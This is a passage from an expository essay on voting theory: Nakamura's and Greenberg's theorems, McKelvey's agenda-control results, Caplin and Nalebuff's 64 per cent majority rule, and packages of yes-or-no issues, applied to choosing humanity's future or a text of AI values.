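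Kumabe and Mihara are interested in "computable" games because some electorates have infinitely many voters. One of their examples is a vote that includes all future generations, whom Baum worried about leaving out. They call a rule computable if a program can determine whether any coalition wins from a description of that coalition. All rules for finitely many voters are computable. When there are infinitely many voters, the program must decide after checking only finitely many of them, so some finite coalition must be able to win by itself.

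In their 2007 paper, Kumabe and Mihara drew two conclusions from this. The first is that a computable rule with no veto player can handle only a limited number of alternatives, even with infinitely many people. Without a veto player, each member of that finite coalition is missing from some other winning coalition, so these coalitions and the finite one have no member in common, and the Nakamura number is at most the size of the finite coalition plus one. The second is that the rule cannot treat everyone alike, because a group of the same size drawn from far enough in the future would lose.

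### Voters whose own preferences cycle

The proof of Nakamura's theorem assumes that no one's preferences run in a circle, but real people's might. Someone comparing complicated worlds two at a time might prefer B to C, C to D and D to B, yet prefer A to all three. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2010) allows such preferences and assumes only that each voter has at least one alternative on the ballot to which they prefer no other. Under this weaker assumption, the core is still guaranteed to be non-empty exactly when the number of alternatives is below the Nakamura number.

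Their proof is even simpler than the original. If the core is empty, then for each alternative there is a winning coalition whose members all prefer something else to it. With fewer alternatives than the Nakamura number, some voter belongs to all of these coalitions. That voter would have no favourite, contrary to the assumption that everyone has one. The argument does not require a finite ballot, so when there is a veto player, the core is non-empty even with infinitely many alternatives, provided that everyone has a favourite.

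The same reasoning applies to a stricter kind of core, which is also never empty when the number of alternatives is below the Nakamura number. Kumabe and Mihara's "core without majority dissatisfaction" excludes an alternative if every member of some winning coalition prefers something else to it, even if each member prefers something different. In one of their examples, three voters have a cycle over *a*, *b* and *c*, and each prefers a different one of the three to a fourth alternative, *d*. Under majority rule, the ordinary core contains only *d*, because no two voters agree on what should replace it. The stricter core is empty, because all three voters prefer something to *d*.

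Under a quota rule, that improvement amounts to very little. Suppose that 100 voters rank four alternatives. At least one alternative must come first in 25 or more rankings, so at most 75 voters can prefer anything else to it. At a quota of 76 it is therefore in the core, and in the stricter core too, even though the other 75 voters might all rank it last. With 1,024 texts and 8.2 billion voters, a quota high enough for a guarantee would make a text unbeaten if it were the favourite of just over 8 million people, even if everybody else ranked it last. Such a text could hardly be described as endorsed by humanity.

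### The worst profile and the actual one

The Nakamura number limits how large a profile's min-max majority can be, but the min-max majority among actual voters may be well below that limit. With four alternatives, guaranteeing a nonempty core whatever the voters' preferences requires a threshold of 76 votes out of 100, but the earlier example of three plans and the status quo needed only 61.

The preference profiles that empty the core at very high quotas are also peculiar. With the 33 questions and a quota of all but one person, the core would be empty if everyone alive shared the same circular ordering of 8.2 billion worlds and differed only in where on the circle their own ranking began. For each pair of neighboring worlds on the circle, everyone except one person would agree about which was better. If humanity were instead deeply divided, with two equal camps holding exactly opposite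 rankings, every pairwise vote would be a tie. At any quota above one half, every world would then be in the core, but none would be a supermajority winner, because a supermajority winner must beat every rival.

The theorem therefore determines what a rule can guarantee before anyone votes. It does not give the probability that a large electorate will produce a cycle at a given quota. It also treats alternatives as unrelated items, although many choices, such as how much to spend on space and how much on Earth, are matters of degree. For policies that vary continuously, a theorem Joseph Greenberg published in 1979 shows that the safe quota depends on the number of dimensions along which they differ. Saari (2014), in *Unifying voting theory from Nakamura’s to Greenberg’s theorems*, offers a common explanation for the two results.

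## Disagreement along many dimensions

A vote on how much of humanity's wealth to spend on settling space has infinitely many possible answers, but unlike a list of separate alternatives, they are ordered. Someone who wants to spend 20 per cent will probably prefer 30 per cent to 40, and there is a compromise between any two figures. Spatial voting theory represents this structure by treating each alternative as a point, with one dimension for each way in which alternatives can differ.

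### One dimension

Suppose 100 voters are choosing the percentage of humanity's wealth to spend on space, and their favourite percentages are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. Their preferences are single-peaked if every voter prefers the closer of any two percentages on the same side of their favourite. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, thinks this may be a reasonable assumption about levels of spending. The assumption fails for a voter who thinks a half-funded space programme is worse than both a fully funded one and none at all.

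The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other alternative by simple majority. If someone proposes a higher figure, the median voter and everyone whose favourite is lower form a majority against it. Any lower figure loses by the same reasoning.

A higher quota widens the core from a point to an interval. With the 100 voters above and a quota of 67, every figure from 34 to 67 per cent is unbeaten. A proposal to go above 34, for instance, wins at most 66 votes, from the voters whose favourites are higher. At a quota of 76, the core runs from 25 to 76 per cent. Miller (2014) shows in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that with single-peaked preferences in one dimension, no quota above one half can produce a cycle or an empty core.

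Supermajority winners are still hard to find. If *x* is put against a slightly higher figure, only people whose favourite is *x* or less vote for it. If it is put against a slightly lower one, only people whose favourite is *x* or more do. At a quota of 67, each group needs at least 67 of the 100 voters, so at least 34 voters must be in both groups and have *x* as their exact favourite. That is unlikely on a finely graded scale, unless people tend to choose round numbers.

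### Plott's symmetry condition

Now suppose that people also disagree about what percentage of the Earth's land to restore to wilderness. Each voter's favourite is a point on a plane, such as (40, 60) for someone who wants 40 per cent of wealth for space and 60 per cent of land for wilderness. The simplest assumption, called Euclidean preferences, is that a voter prefers whichever of two points is closer to their favourite. Osborne shows that a point is then unbeaten under simple majority exactly when it is a median in every direction. This means that every line through the point has at least half of the voters' favourites on each side, counting any on the line for both sides.

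In 1967 the economist Charles Plott found that, in the usual case with an odd number of voters, a point is unbeaten only if it is one voter's favourite and the other voters' favourites form pairs in exactly opposite directions from it. Five voters with favourites at (50, 50), (30, 50), (70, 50), (50, 30) and (50, 70) meet this symmetry condition, and (50, 50) beats every other point. If the last voter's favourite moves to (54, 70), three of the five prefer (51, 49.9) to (50, 50), and every other point also loses to some alternative. Saari illustrates the same fragility with a diagram in which a slight change in one voter's preferences leaves the core empty.

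The requirement still holds when a smooth spread of millions of voters replaces the five. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, proved that the voters who want to move in any given range of directions must exactly balance those who want to move the opposite way. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that, in spaces of this kind, even modest differences in taste violate several other conditions that rule out majority cycles.

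One exception is when voters measure distance by adding up the differences on each dimension, as a walker does in a city with a grid of streets. Osborne shows that with two dimensions, the point at the median of each dimension is then unbeaten. With three or more dimensions, this can fail.

Electorates of four are another exception. If the four favourites are the corners of a square, the centre is unbeaten under simple majority, since no three voters would all gain from leaving it. It does not beat every other point, though, because a point slightly closer to one side ties with it, two votes to two. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2022), in *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters*, proved that such ties are typical of even electorates: when the core is a single point inside the space, and is the favourite of at most one voter, some other point ties with it.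 Their later paper, *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026), shows that for Euclidean preferences a chain of majority votes can still reach the unbeaten point from anywhere. But large even electorates seldom have such a point. According to Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey (2019), in *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals*, the probability of a core in the plane falls rapidly towards zero as the number of voters grows, and in three or more dimensions it is zero.

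### Majority votes that lead anywhere

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed what can happen without Plott's symmetry. Suppose that the favourite policies of voters 1, 2 and 3 are (40, 40), (60, 40) and (40, 60), and that the current policy, (45, 45), lies between them. Someone makes six proposals in turn.

| Vote | Current policy | Proposal | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (45, 45) | (54, 54) | 2 and 3 |
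| 2 | (54, 54) | (27, 54) | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | (27, 54) | (27, 27) | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (27, 27) | (72, 72) | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | (72, 72) | (9, 72) | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | (9, 72) | (9, 9) | 1 and 2 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet all three voters like the final policy much less than the one they started with. For each proposal, the proposer chooses two voters and reflects the current policy in the line through their favourite policies. The mirror image is as far from each of those favourites as the current policy is, so a proposal just short of it is closer to both. Repeating this with different pairs moves the policy further and further out.

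A majority will accept any chosen target in place of a policy that is far enough away from it. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that if voters have Euclidean preferences and no point is unbeaten, some sequence of majority votes leads from any point to any other. Someone who knew everybody's preferences and controlled the agenda could therefore obtain any outcome, as long as people always voted for the closer option.

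In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, and to other rules that always let one side win. The extension does not cover supermajority rules, because they can deadlock, but they can still permit a series of changes like the one in the table. If each voter there stood for a bloc of 33 people, every proposal would pass with 66 votes out of 99, so a quota of exactly two-thirds would allow all six steps.

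In practice, the agenda-setter's power has limits. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, measure them with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. A median line has at most half of the voters' favourites on either side. A single vote can move policy farther from the yolk's centre by at most twice its radius. In the three-voter example, the radius is about 6 points, so policy can move far from the centre quickly. Miller reports that in simulations with several hundred scattered voters, the radius is typically about a quarter of what it is in small committees. Moving policy far from the centre would then take a long series of proposals, many of them on the opposite side of the space from the one before, and it is hard to imagine voters tolerating that.

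The yolk is larger when voters form clusters. Miller describes 435 voters split into a cluster of 218 and a cluster of 217. The yolk lies against the inner edge of the larger cluster, and if one voter switched clusters, it would move to the inner edge of the other.

### Greenberg's theorem

A higher quota relaxes the symmetry that Plott's condition requires. With 100 voters and a quota of 67, a point is unbeaten as long as no line through it has 67 or more voters' favourites strictly on one side. *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting* (Slutsky, 1979) gives the corresponding conditions for more general preferences. These conditions are for checking a particular point when the voters' preferences are known. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) instead gives the quota that guarantees an unbeaten point whatever the voters want.

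The theorem assumes that the set of alternatives is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edges, and convex, meaning that any mixture of two available alternatives is also available. It also assumes that each voter's preferences are continuous, so that a tiny change in an alternative never causes a sudden reversal, and convex, so that if two alternatives are at least as good as a third, any mixture of them is too. If the set has *d* dimensions, the core is non-empty for every profile of such preferences exactly when the quota is more than *d*/(*d* + 1) of the voters.

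| Dimensions | Quota needed | Minority that can block any change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 50% | About 50% |
| 2 | More than 66.7% | About 33.3% |
| 9 | More than 90% | About 10% |
| 99 | More than 99% | About 1% |

The Nakamura formula requires a quota above 1 − 1/*m* for a ballot of *m* alternatives, which matches the bound for *d* dimensions when *m* = *d* + 1. Greenberg derived the rule for finite ballots from his spatial theorem. The simplest shape with *d* dimensions also has *d* + 1 corners. A line segment has two, a triangle three and a tetrahedron four.

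With Euclidean preferences, a short argument explains the match. A rubber band can be pictured around the favourite policies of everyone in a winning coalition. If the current policy is outside the band, all the members would gain by moving to the nearest point inside it. If the policy is inside the band, no move pleases them all. The core therefore consists of the points inside every winning coalition's band, a result Martin and colleagues credit to Saari.

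If the quota is above *d*/(*d* + 1), the Nakamura number is more than *d* + 1, so any *d* + 1 winning coalitions have a member in common. That voter's favourite is inside the bands of all those coalitions. By Helly's theorem, a standard result in geometry, if every *d* + 1 of a finite collection of convex regions in *d* dimensions share a point, then some point is in all the regions. So some point is inside every band, and the core is not empty.

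Matters of degree therefore need lower quotas than yes-or-no questions. The 33 yes-or-no questions put to all of humanity required unanimity, but 33 sliding scales require just over 97 per cent, and ten require only about 91 per cent. The quotas are lower because mixtures are available and, by assumption, no voter thinks a mixture of two worlds would be worse than either.

The number of dimensions on which people disagree also matters. If all the voters' favourite policies lie on one straight line and their preferences are Euclidean, any quota above one half guarantees a core, even if policy could vary in a hundred other ways. A long constitution for an AI may contain dozens of adjustable provisions while most of the disagreement follows one or two underlying divisions.

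Greenberg's quotas guarantee a nonempty core even for the worst profile of preferences. With 435 voters in the plane, that guarantee requires a quota of 291, but Miller found that 230 was enough both for the two clusters described above and for a scattered electorate. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff 1991) gives conditions under which 64 per cent is enough in more than one dimension.

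Saari asked in how many dimensions an unbeaten point can exist and survive small changes in everyone's preferences. If the point is some voter's favourite, the answer is up to 2*q* − *n*. With 100 voters and a quota of 67, Greenberg's guarantee covers at most two dimensions, but such points are possible in as many as 34. Saari explains that if 33 voters already oppose the current policy, replacing it still requires winning over 34 who support it, and each of them might want a concession on a different issue. With billions of voters and a two-thirds quota, the limit would be in the billions of dimensions. However, this only shows that a stable core exists for some combinations of voter preferences, and humanity's might not be one of them.

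### Three camps

Three equal camps are enough to reach Greenberg's bound in the plane. If 33 people hold each of the three favourites from the table of six votes, and the quota is 66, any policy can be defeated. The three lines that join the camps have no point in common, so at least one of them does not pass through the current policy. The point on that line closest to the current policy is nearer to both of the camps it joins than the current policy is, so the 66 people in those camps vote to move there.

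Averaging the three favourites does not help. The average is about (46.7, 46.7), but camps 2 and 3 both prefer (50, 50). Camps 1 and 3 would then replace (50, 50) with (40, 50), and so on.

Raising the quota by one vote, to 67, changes the core from empty to the whole triangle. A winning coalition now needs members from all three camps, and any move from a point in the triangle takes policy further from at least one of them. The core even includes the three corners, where one camp gets exactly what it wants and the other 66 people would prefer to move. The rule goes from instability to indecision, with no quota in between that selects a central compromise.

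Miller considers such profiles highly contrived when the quota is close to two-thirds, and exactly equal camps are indeed unlikely. If the camps had 40, 30 and 29 members, the two smaller ones would have only 59 votes between them, and the largest camp's favourite would be unbeaten at a quota of 66. But if the quota were lowered to 59, any two camps could again outvote the third.

### Dividing a fixed stock

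Dividing the available resources and letting everyone do as they like with their share is the worst case for stability if people care only about how much they get. It still seems a natural approach when people want very different worlds.

When *n* people vote on how to divide a fixed stock, every division loses to another by all but one of the votes. Someone must have a positive share, and splitting that share equally among the others makes each of them better off. If five people have 20 units each, four of them can take the fifth person's 20 and have 25 each. That division also loses, because the fifth person can join three of the four in taking everything from the remaining one.

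Greenberg's theorem gives the same result. A division among *n* people has *n* − 1 dimensions, because the last share is whatever the others leave. The quota must therefore exceed *n* − 1 votes, which means unanimity. But under unanimity, nothing can beat a division that uses up the whole stock, even one that gives everything to a single person. A vote on a few shared policies might involve only a few dimensions of disagreement, but dividing the future among 8.2 billion people involves almost as many dimensions as there are people.

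When the core is empty, theorists often look for a larger set of reasonable outcomes. One candidate is the uncovered set, which Miller proposed in 1980. It contains every alternative that can defeat every other, either directly or through one intermediate alternative. In ordinary spatial votes under simple majority, it lies near the centre, within four times the yolk's radius. But *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* cites proofs that it excludes no alternatives in purely distributive politics.

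A high quota still helps, because it limits how much a coalition can gain by overturning an equal division. If two-thirds of the voters take everything from the remaining third, their shares rise by 50 per cent. At a quota of 90 per cent, the smallest winning coalition gains about 11 per cent, and at 99 per cent it gains about 1 per cent. If all but one of 8.2 billion people took the last person's share, each would gain roughly one part in 8.2 billion, and hardly anyone would bother to vote for that. The core is empty in all these cases, but the incentive to upset the division weakens as the quota rises.

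The result also depends on voters being selfish. If more than a third of them rank an equal division first because they think it is fair, no alternative can get the two-thirds majority needed to replace it. The proposal to share out the future therefore needs either enough people who value the division for its own sake or some protection against a later vote.

### Packages of yes-or-no issues

Voting on one dimension at a time can also make the outcome more stable. With single-peaked preferences of the kind above, this leads to the median on each dimension, and no proposal that changes only one dimension can defeat the result. For the three voters in the table of six votes, the medians are 40 per cent for space and 40 per cent for wilderness, which is voter 1's first choice. Voters 2 and 3 would both prefer (50, 50), but they cannot reach that outcome by changing one figure at a time.

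Miller points out that the result also depends on the choice of dimensions. Suppose the same three people vote first on the sum of the two percentages and then on the difference between them. Their favourite sums are 80, 100 and 100, and their favourite differences are 0, 20 and −20. The medians are a sum of 100 and a difference of 0, so the outcome is (50, 50) instead of (40, 40).

Yes-or-no issues can cause similar trouble. Day and Johnson (2024), in *Equilibria in a Hypercube Spatial Voting Model*, treat each combination of answers as a corner of a hypercube, a cube with one dimension per issue. Each voter prefers whichever of two combinations matches their own answers on more issues. In one of their examples, five voters answer three questions, which might be these:

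| Voter | Settle other planets? | Let parents choose genes? | Extend lifespans without limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

"No" wins each question by three votes to two. But voters 3, 4 and 5 each favor "yes" on two of the three questions, so they prefer a package of three yeses to one of three noes. The package of winning answers therefore loses to its opposite.

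Any package other than the majority package gives the minority answer to at least one question. A package that switches only that answer beats it with the votes of everyone on the majority side of that question. So when no question is tied, only the majority package can be unbeaten under simple majority. Here the majority package loses, so the core is empty.

Day and Johnson proved that the majority package is unbeaten if at least three-quarters of voters support the winning answer on every issue. Suppose more than half of the voters preferred a rival package. Those voters would agree with the majority answer on fewer than half of the issues where the two packages differ. Even if all the other voters agreed with it on every one of those issues, average support for the majority answers would be below three-quarters, so at least one issue would fail to meet the three-quarters condition.

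A slightly smaller supermajority is enough to guarantee an unbeaten package when there are few issues. Two-thirds is enough for three issues, and about 72 per cent is enough for ten. Below these levels, Day and Johnson can always construct an electorate with no unbeaten package. Just under half of its voters agree with the majority on every issue, and the rest disagree with the majority on barely more than half of the issues.

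Weaker majorities can still be safe if people's views combine in the right way. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters want only the first of three changes, 30 per cent want only the second, 30 per cent want only the third, and 10 per cent want all three. Each change has 60 per cent against it, and the package with no changes is unbeaten. To tell whether a package can be beaten, one therefore has to know which views people hold together as well as the result on each issue.

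The danger is greatest when the electorate consists of two groups with opposite leanings. In another of Day and Johnson's examples, a third of the voters answer yes to each question with probability one-fifth, and the other two-thirds with probability three-fifths. "No" wins every question with about 53 per cent of the vote. But when there are many questions, almost everyone in the larger group answers yes more often than no, so nearly two-thirds of all voters prefer the all-yes package, which reverses every decision.

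Day and Johnson considered only simple majorities, but the averaging argument also works for higher quotas. For a quota *q*, as a share of the voters, the majority package is unbeaten if it has at least 1 − *q*/2 support on every issue. It beats every other package at that quota if its support on every issue is at least (1 + *q*)/2.

| Quota | Support on every issue that guarantees the package is unbeaten | Support on every issue that guarantees it beats all others |
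|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 75% | 75% |
| Two-thirds | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 90% | 55% | 95% |

Suppose a text of AI values has ten optional clauses, and voters judge versions by counting the clauses they agree with. If at least two-thirds of voters support the winning side on each clause, no other version can get two-thirds of the vote against the resulting text. This requirement is much less demanding than the near-unanimity needed in the worst case. For the text to defeat every other version by two-thirds, 83.3 per cent support on each clause would be enough, and at least two-thirds support on each would be necessary.

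Real voters may not count clauses in this way. Someone might reject any text that allows an AI to resist being shut down, whatever else it contains. Others might support a clause giving an AI more independence only if another clause lets outsiders inspect it. If so, voting on each clause separately would not show which complete text people prefer.

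## Conditions under which a 64 per cent rule is enough

Greenberg's quotas approach unanimity as the number of dimensions grows, because they have to work for every electorate, including one split into equal and distant camps. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff asked how low the quota could go if opinion varies more smoothly. They published their first answer, *On 64%-Majority Rule*, in Econometrica in 1988 and extended it in 1991. If voters' favourite policies form a single hump that thins out quickly enough, and their preferences have a suitable form, a 64 per cent quota always leaves some outcome unbeaten, however many dimensions there are. That outcome is the favourite of the "mean voter", an imaginary person whose position is the average of everyone's.

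### A voter in every winning coalition

When voters have Euclidean preferences on a plane, a vote between two policies divides them along a straight line, halfway between the policies and at right angles to the line joining them. In three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and in higher dimensions it is a hyperplane.

Under Caplin and Nalebuff's assumptions, any side of such a boundary with more than about 63.2 per cent of the voters must contain the mean voter. Every coalition of 64 per cent therefore includes the mean voter. This gives the mean voter the same power as a veto player in Nakamura's theorem, although no rule grants that power. As a result, no option can beat the mean voter's favourite, and cycles cannot occur.

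The figure of 63.2 per cent comes from geometry. Suppose voters' favourites are evenly spread over a triangle. The mean voter's position is the triangle's centre of mass, which is two-thirds of the way from any corner to the opposite side. A line through the centre parallel to that side cuts off a smaller triangle at the corner, with two-thirds of the original's height and width, and so four-ninths of its area. The remaining five-ninths of the voters, or 55.6 per cent, are on the other side of the line. A challenger just over the line on their side can win nearly all of their votes against the mean position.

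In *d* dimensions, the worst shape is a cone or pyramid. Its centre of mass is *d*/(*d* + 1) of the way from the tip to the base, so the part nearer the tip contains (*d*/(*d* + 1))ᵈ of the voters. The largest possible majority against the centre is therefore 1 − (*d*/(*d* + 1))ᵈ. *Data depth and floating body* (Nagy, Schütt and Werner, 2018) credits Grünbaum and Hammer with independent proofs that no convex shape divides more unevenly when cut through its centre of mass. As *d* grows, this majority rises towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2 per cent, and 64 is the next whole percentage.

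| Dimensions | Even spread over a convex region | Concave density | Log-concave density | Any distribution (Greenberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55.6% | 63.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 57.8% | 63.2% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.0% | 63.2% | 75% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 99.0% |

The middle three columns give the largest majority that can form against the mean voter's favourite. In one dimension, the largest majority that can form against the median voter's favourite is smaller, which is why Greenberg's figure is lower there. In the triangle, though, no point has a smaller maximum majority against it than the centre.

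### How smooth opinion has to be

The density of voters, *f*, measures how many voters' favourites lie near each point. The 1988 result assumes that *f* is concave over a convex region containing all the voters. This means that *f*(λ*a* + (1 − λ)*b*) ≥ λ*f*(*a*) + (1 − λ)*f*(*b*) for any two points *a* and *b* in the region and any λ between 0 and 1. If the density is 9 at one point and 1 at another, it must be at least 5 halfway between them.

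The 1991 paper's conditions are weaker. They cover log-concave densities, for which only the logarithm of *f* has to satisfy that inequality. In the same example, the density at the halfway point need only be 3. A bell curve is log-concave, but its flattening tails keep it from being concave. Neither concavity nor log-concavity allows a density to have two humps with a dip between them.

*Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures* (Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues, 2025) gives a very short proof of the bound. For log-concave densities, the proof uses only each voter's position along a line at right angles to the boundary. The density along that line is still log-concave, by a theorem of Prékopa and Borell that Caplin and Nalebuff also used. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of voters at or below *t*. Then log *F* is concave, so its value at the mean position is at least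 its average over all the voters. *F* at a voter's own position is that voter's rank in the electorate, and the ranks run evenly from 0 to 1, so the average of their natural logarithms is −1. *F* at the mean is therefore at least 1/*e*, and at least that share of voters, about 36.8 per cent, is on each side of the boundary.

A lopsided electorate can reach this limit. Suppose that voters want to spend an average of 10 per cent of humanity's wealth on space, and that the share who want to spend more than a given figure halves each time the figure rises by 6.9 percentage points. About 63.2 per cent of voters then want to spend less than the average. If opinion instead follows a symmetrical bell curve in every direction, no majority forms against the mean. Even if physical or other limits on policy cut off half of the bell curve, as long as the remaining region is convex, a bound by Fradelizi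 and colleagues implies that no majority against the mean exceeds 57.5 per cent.

The bound gets worse when extreme opinions are common. If the share of voters who want at least a given figure falls to an eighth each time the figure doubles, the majority against the mean can reach 70.4 per cent. If the share falls only to a quarter, the majority can reach 75 per cent. The general formula for this limit is 1 − (1/(1 + *s*))^(1/*s*). Here *s* is 1/*d* for an even spread, approaches 0 for log-concave densities, and is −1/3 and −1/2 in the last two examples. Fradelizi and colleagues proved that once *s* is −1 or lower, majorities against the mean can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

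The argument so far assumes a continuous density of voters, but real electorates consist of separate people. Nagy and colleagues report that if voters are drawn at random from a distribution, the shares on each side of every boundary approach the distribution's own shares as the electorate grows. With a few dozen dimensions, billions of voters would be plenty for a close match.

The 64 per cent rule is less reliable for a small committee. *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) argues that the supermajority used to elect the doge agreed with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula. The final vote required 25 of 41 electors, or 61 per cent, which is enough if voters' preferences are spread evenly in up to seven dimensions but is below the general limit of 64 per cent. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) points out that this reading assumes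 social consensus and many voters. With 41 randomly chosen electors, the share on one side of a boundary could easily be seven or eight percentage points away from its expected value. Molinari instead models Venice as two factions, and in that model the high quota mainly gives the minority some bargaining power.

### Preferences that fit the theorem

The proof works for any preferences that put a flat boundary between the two sides in every vote, not just Euclidean ones. In 1978 the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont described a wider class, called intermediate preferences. With these, if two voters both prefer *x* to *y*, so does anyone whose characteristics lie between theirs. This holds, for example, when voters score each policy by a weighted sum of its fixed features and differ only in the weights.

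Such a model can include people who want the same policy but have different priorities. One voter might care ten times as much about wilderness as about space, and another the reverse. Treating these priorities as additional characteristics adds dimensions, but the log-concave bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. The mean voter then has average weights, so the unbeaten outcome may differ from the average of people's favourites.

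A 64 per cent rule can also be enough when the ballot is not continuous. Suppose each voter assigns a positive or negative score to a "yes" on each of the 33 earlier questions, and prefers the package with the highest total. If these scores have a log-concave distribution, no other package can beat the one that says yes wherever the average score is positive under a 64 per cent rule. Without assumptions about voters, guaranteeing an unbeaten package on the same ballot required unanimity.

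One could go further and let each voter give every possible world its own score. Such scores can represent any ranking, so the model would no longer restrict the form of preferences. But the distribution of scores would have to be log-concave across billions of dimensions, and it is hard to see why it would be. In general, giving individual voters more freedom requires stronger assumptions about how they differ from one another.

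### Preferences over worlds that break the bound

The most obvious danger is that people fall into separate clusters, like the three equal camps that can replace any policy with two-thirds of the vote. Two clusters are less dangerous. If 80 per cent of voters share one favourite and 20 per cent share another, the mean voter's favourite loses by 80 to 20, but the larger group's favourite is unbeaten. The core can therefore be non-empty even when Caplin and Nalebuff's assumptions fail.

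The damage also depends on how many voters are in the clusters. Suppose that 80 per cent of voters belong to three equal clusters and the other 20 per cent are spread symmetrically around the clusters' centre. A challenger to the centre can then win at most two of the clusters and half of the remaining voters, or 63.3 per cent, which is still below 64.

A more general calculation covers voters whose preferences break the assumptions in any way. Let *c* be their share of the electorate, and suppose they all vote for whichever challenger does best. At most 63.2 per cent of the other voters will join them against the option that the mean voter among those others likes best. The challenger therefore gets at most *c* + 0.632 × (1 − *c*) of the vote, which is 66.9 per cent when *c* is 10 per cent.

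| Quota | Largest share of misfits for which an unbeaten outcome is certain |
|---|---|
| 64% | 2% |
| Two-thirds | 9% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 90% | 72% |

A 64 per cent quota may not be enough if the assumptions fail, so a designer who doubts them has good reason to choose a higher one.

Absolute religious or moral prohibitions violate the assumptions because they put an infinite weight on one feature of a world, and infinite weights have no useful average. A single widely held prohibition can still make the outcome more stable. If 37 per cent of voters reject any world in which parents choose their children's genes, no such world can get 64 per cent against one that forbids the practice. Instability is more likely when several blocs have incompatible prohibitions, because *m* equal blocs can then form the rotating cycle described earlier, with majorities of 1 − 1/*m*.

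Self-interest is worse still, because for any division of a fixed stock there is another that all but one of the voters would prefer. Adding voters does not smooth out the distribution, because each new person brings a new favourite outcome (having everything) and a new dimension. But a two-thirds quota would still leave some division unbeaten if only 9 per cent of people voted for their own share and everyone else's views met the conditions.

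The 64 per cent bound can fail even in one dimension if preferences do not weaken smoothly with distance. Suppose a third of voters would most like no space programme, then a half-sized one, then a full one. Another third prefer a half-sized programme, then a full one, then none. The last third think a half-sized programme would be a waste, so they rank a full one first, none second and a half-sized one last. Having no programme then beats a half-sized one, a half-sized one beats a full one, and a full one beats none, all by two to one. With more possible sizes and similarly odd rankings, the majorities can approach unanimity.

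Some departures from Euclidean preferences help, however. In *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria*, Humphreys and Laver (2009) studied voters who use city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension. They found that the point at the median of every dimension can be unbeaten under simple majority in any number of dimensions, and they gave the exact conditions for this. They also argued that city-block preferences match research on human perception better than many smooth ones do.

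### Which way voters want to move

We can sometimes check whether a policy is unbeaten without knowing the whole distribution of favourites. Slutsky used voters' gradients, where a voter's gradient at a policy is the direction of change that would please that voter most. Under Slutsky's rules, *y* does not beat *x* if the number of voters who prefer *x* is at least α/(1 − α) times the number who prefer *y*. Simple majority corresponds to α = 0.5. With α = 0.36, 36 voters who prefer *x* are enough to block 64 who prefer *y*.

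Slutsky gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be unbeaten, stated in terms of voters' gradients (the directions in which they would most like to change it). In the simplest case, preferences are smooth, every voter likes a mixture of two equally good policies better than either, and the policy is not at the edge of what is possible. Under a 64 per cent rule (α = 0.36), such a policy is unbeaten exactly when no plane through it has more than 64 per cent of the gradients pointing to one side. Simple majority requires a much more exact balance, as McKelvey and colleagues showed for large electorates. In principle, one could test a draft text of AI values this way by asking people how they would most like to amend it.

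Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, guarantee an unbeaten policy by limiting the directions of change that each voter would accept. A voter with ordinary Euclidean preferences will accept some change in any direction less than 90 degrees from the direct route to their favourite policy. Crès and Tvede assume that all the changes a voter would accept lie in a narrower cone. If the angle between the cone's axis and its edge is always less than 45 degrees, some policy is unbeaten under simple majority rule in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, 60 degrees is enough.

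The proof uses the fact that any two majorities share a voter. If two proposals would each defeat the current policy, some voter supports both. Both proposals then lie in that voter's cone, so their directions from the current policy are less than 90 degrees apart. This holds for every pair of winning proposals, so they all lie on the same side of some plane through the current policy, and the current policy cannot be a mixture of them. But by a fixed-point theorem, if every policy lost to another, at least one would be a mixture of the policies that beat it. So some policy must be unbeaten.

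Voters might have such narrow cones because they are unsure what they want, find the alternatives unclear, or dislike change. In one version of the model, considering a new policy takes effort, so a voter supports it only if it is close enough to their favourite. The 45-degree condition holds if voters support a change only when it brings policy at least 30 per cent closer to their favourite. In two dimensions, 14 per cent is enough. A typical electorate may need much less caution. If 100 voters have favourites scattered at random over a sphere with very many dimensions, the average favourite is almost certainly unbeaten when voters insist on an improvement of half a per cent.

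Crès and Tvede cite experiments in which people had incomplete or inconsistent preferences, and think this may help to explain why real majority voting is so stable. But if people who "knew more" and "thought faster" were also surer of what they wanted, coherent extrapolated volition would widen their cones and remove this source of stability. The model also allows a voter to favour *y* when *x* is in place and *x* when *y* is in place, so a policy might survive only because it came first.

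### Unbeaten without 64 per cent support

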